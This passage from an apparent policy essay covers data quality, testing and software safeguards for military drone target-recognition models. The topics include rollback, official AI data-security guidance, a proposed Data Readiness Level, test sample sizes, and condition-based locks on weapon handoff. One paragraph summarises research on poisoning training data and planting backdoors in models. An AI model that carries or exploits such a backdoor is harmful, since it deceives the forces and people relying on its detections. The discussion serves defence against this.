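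Keeping the previous model ready means keeping its weights, thresholds and software, and practising the switch back on the actual drones. Someone should also decide beforehand what would trigger the switch, for example a set drop in recall for any important vehicle type on the trusted test. Switching back helps when an update has introduced the fault, but not when the error has been in the archive all along. The old model may also be useless if the enemy has since changed its camouflage.

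### The official guidance

*AI Data Security* is the closest thing to an official checklist for training data. The NSA wrote it with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and Britain. The agencies announced it in May 2025 in CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), which encourages defence contractors and owners of national security systems to review it. It includes most of the checks from the first few hours, as well as checks for missing metadata and advice to keep training and evaluation data from overlapping. It doesn't set a maximum label error rate or a test set size.

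A force should apply two of the agencies' recommendations with care. The first is to remove statistically unusual examples before training, because some may be poisoned. In a combat archive, unusual examples also include rare launchers and vehicles under new camouflage, so a person should look at them before anyone deletes them. The second is to add more clean data to outnumber a small number of poisoned examples. Later experiments cast doubt on this. Souly and colleagues found that a fixed number of poisoned documents still worked in much larger datasets, and Clarke and colleagues found that closely matching clean data sometimes made a backdoor stronger.

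DoD Manual 5000.101 (2024) sets procedures for operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. DoD's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers testing during development, and its *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) does the same for autonomous systems. The second guidebook includes adversarial testing, continuous testing and runtime assurance, meaning automatic safeguards that act while the system operates. Like Directive 3000.09, these three documents are not statutes, so the Barrier Removal Board could presumably waive parts of them.

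Browne and Bailey, an Air Force test pilot and a professor at the National Intelligence University, want the Pentagon to formally assess data when it decides whether a system is ready. The Pentagon's existing scale runs from 1, for a basic principle, to 9, for a system proven in operations. They point out that an AI model could reach level 7, a prototype shown in an operational environment, and still fail on images unlike its training data. They propose adding a Data Readiness Level. Assessors would ask whether the data covers day and night, different terrain and different enemy tactics, how it was checked, and what is missing. A drone model trained only on summer images would get a low level for winter. One trained mostly on simulated images might get a moderate level, provided it is validated on real images as soon as possible.

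The proposal allows for urgency. A force could field a system with a known shortfall if commanders knew about it and had a plan to limit the harm, and a wartime process could be quicker as long as it kept the essential checks. Browne and Bailey, writing in a personal capacity, want independent assessors to do the work, to counter developers' optimism. But they don't define the levels numerically, so two assessors could easily disagree about the same archive. Counts of separate flights for each vehicle type and condition would give them a firmer basis for discussion.

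### What more staff can't speed up

Extra annotators can speed up labelling, but they can't increase the number of encounters available for testing. Suppose crews film a rare missile launcher once a fortnight, and the force wants 95% confidence that its detector misses the launcher in fewer than 10% of encounters. If the detector misses none, the force needs 29 separate encounters, which take 58 weeks to collect. One miss raises that to 46 encounters and 92 weeks.

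A near deadline can also rule out testing in some seasons. A force that begins collecting images in May will have none with snow until winter, unless an ally or an older archive can supply some from a similar sensor. Simulated snow may help with training, but testing on it only measures how well the model handles simulated snow.

Independent ground truth often arrives late or never. Troops may not reach a wreck for months, and a vehicle that drove away leaves nothing to inspect. Even under pressure, it is better to leave the uncertain cases out of the main score and report how many there were than to fall back on the analyst's original label. The remaining cases are probably easier than average, and the score should be read with that in mind.

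### Will restrictions survive combat?

Experienced officers may object that people won't obey these limits. A crew under fire will use whatever software it has, even in fog or at an untested angle. Even commanders working well away from the front did not act on warnings about old intelligence before the Minab strike. The crew will sometimes be right to ignore the limits, because a detector with half its usual recall may still be worth using if the alternative is to search by eye with minutes left.

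A limit in the software is a much stronger safeguard than a line in a manual. The program can compare the camera, altitude and date with a list of permitted conditions. Outside those conditions, it can still show possible targets but block their transfer to a weapon. An officer outside the crew could lift the block for a fixed period, with the officer's name and reason recorded in the log. The time limit and the log help prevent an exception from becoming the normal setting unnoticed.

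Software locks also carry risks, because a faulty altimeter could cause a lock to disable a working system during an attack. A force might therefore use locks for strikes and only warnings for searches. The crew also needs a practised fallback, such as manual control, and analysts who answer referrals quickly, because people will find a way round a rule that leaves them no other way to do their job. If one unit asks for exceptions every week, its logs show which conditions the next collection flights should cover.
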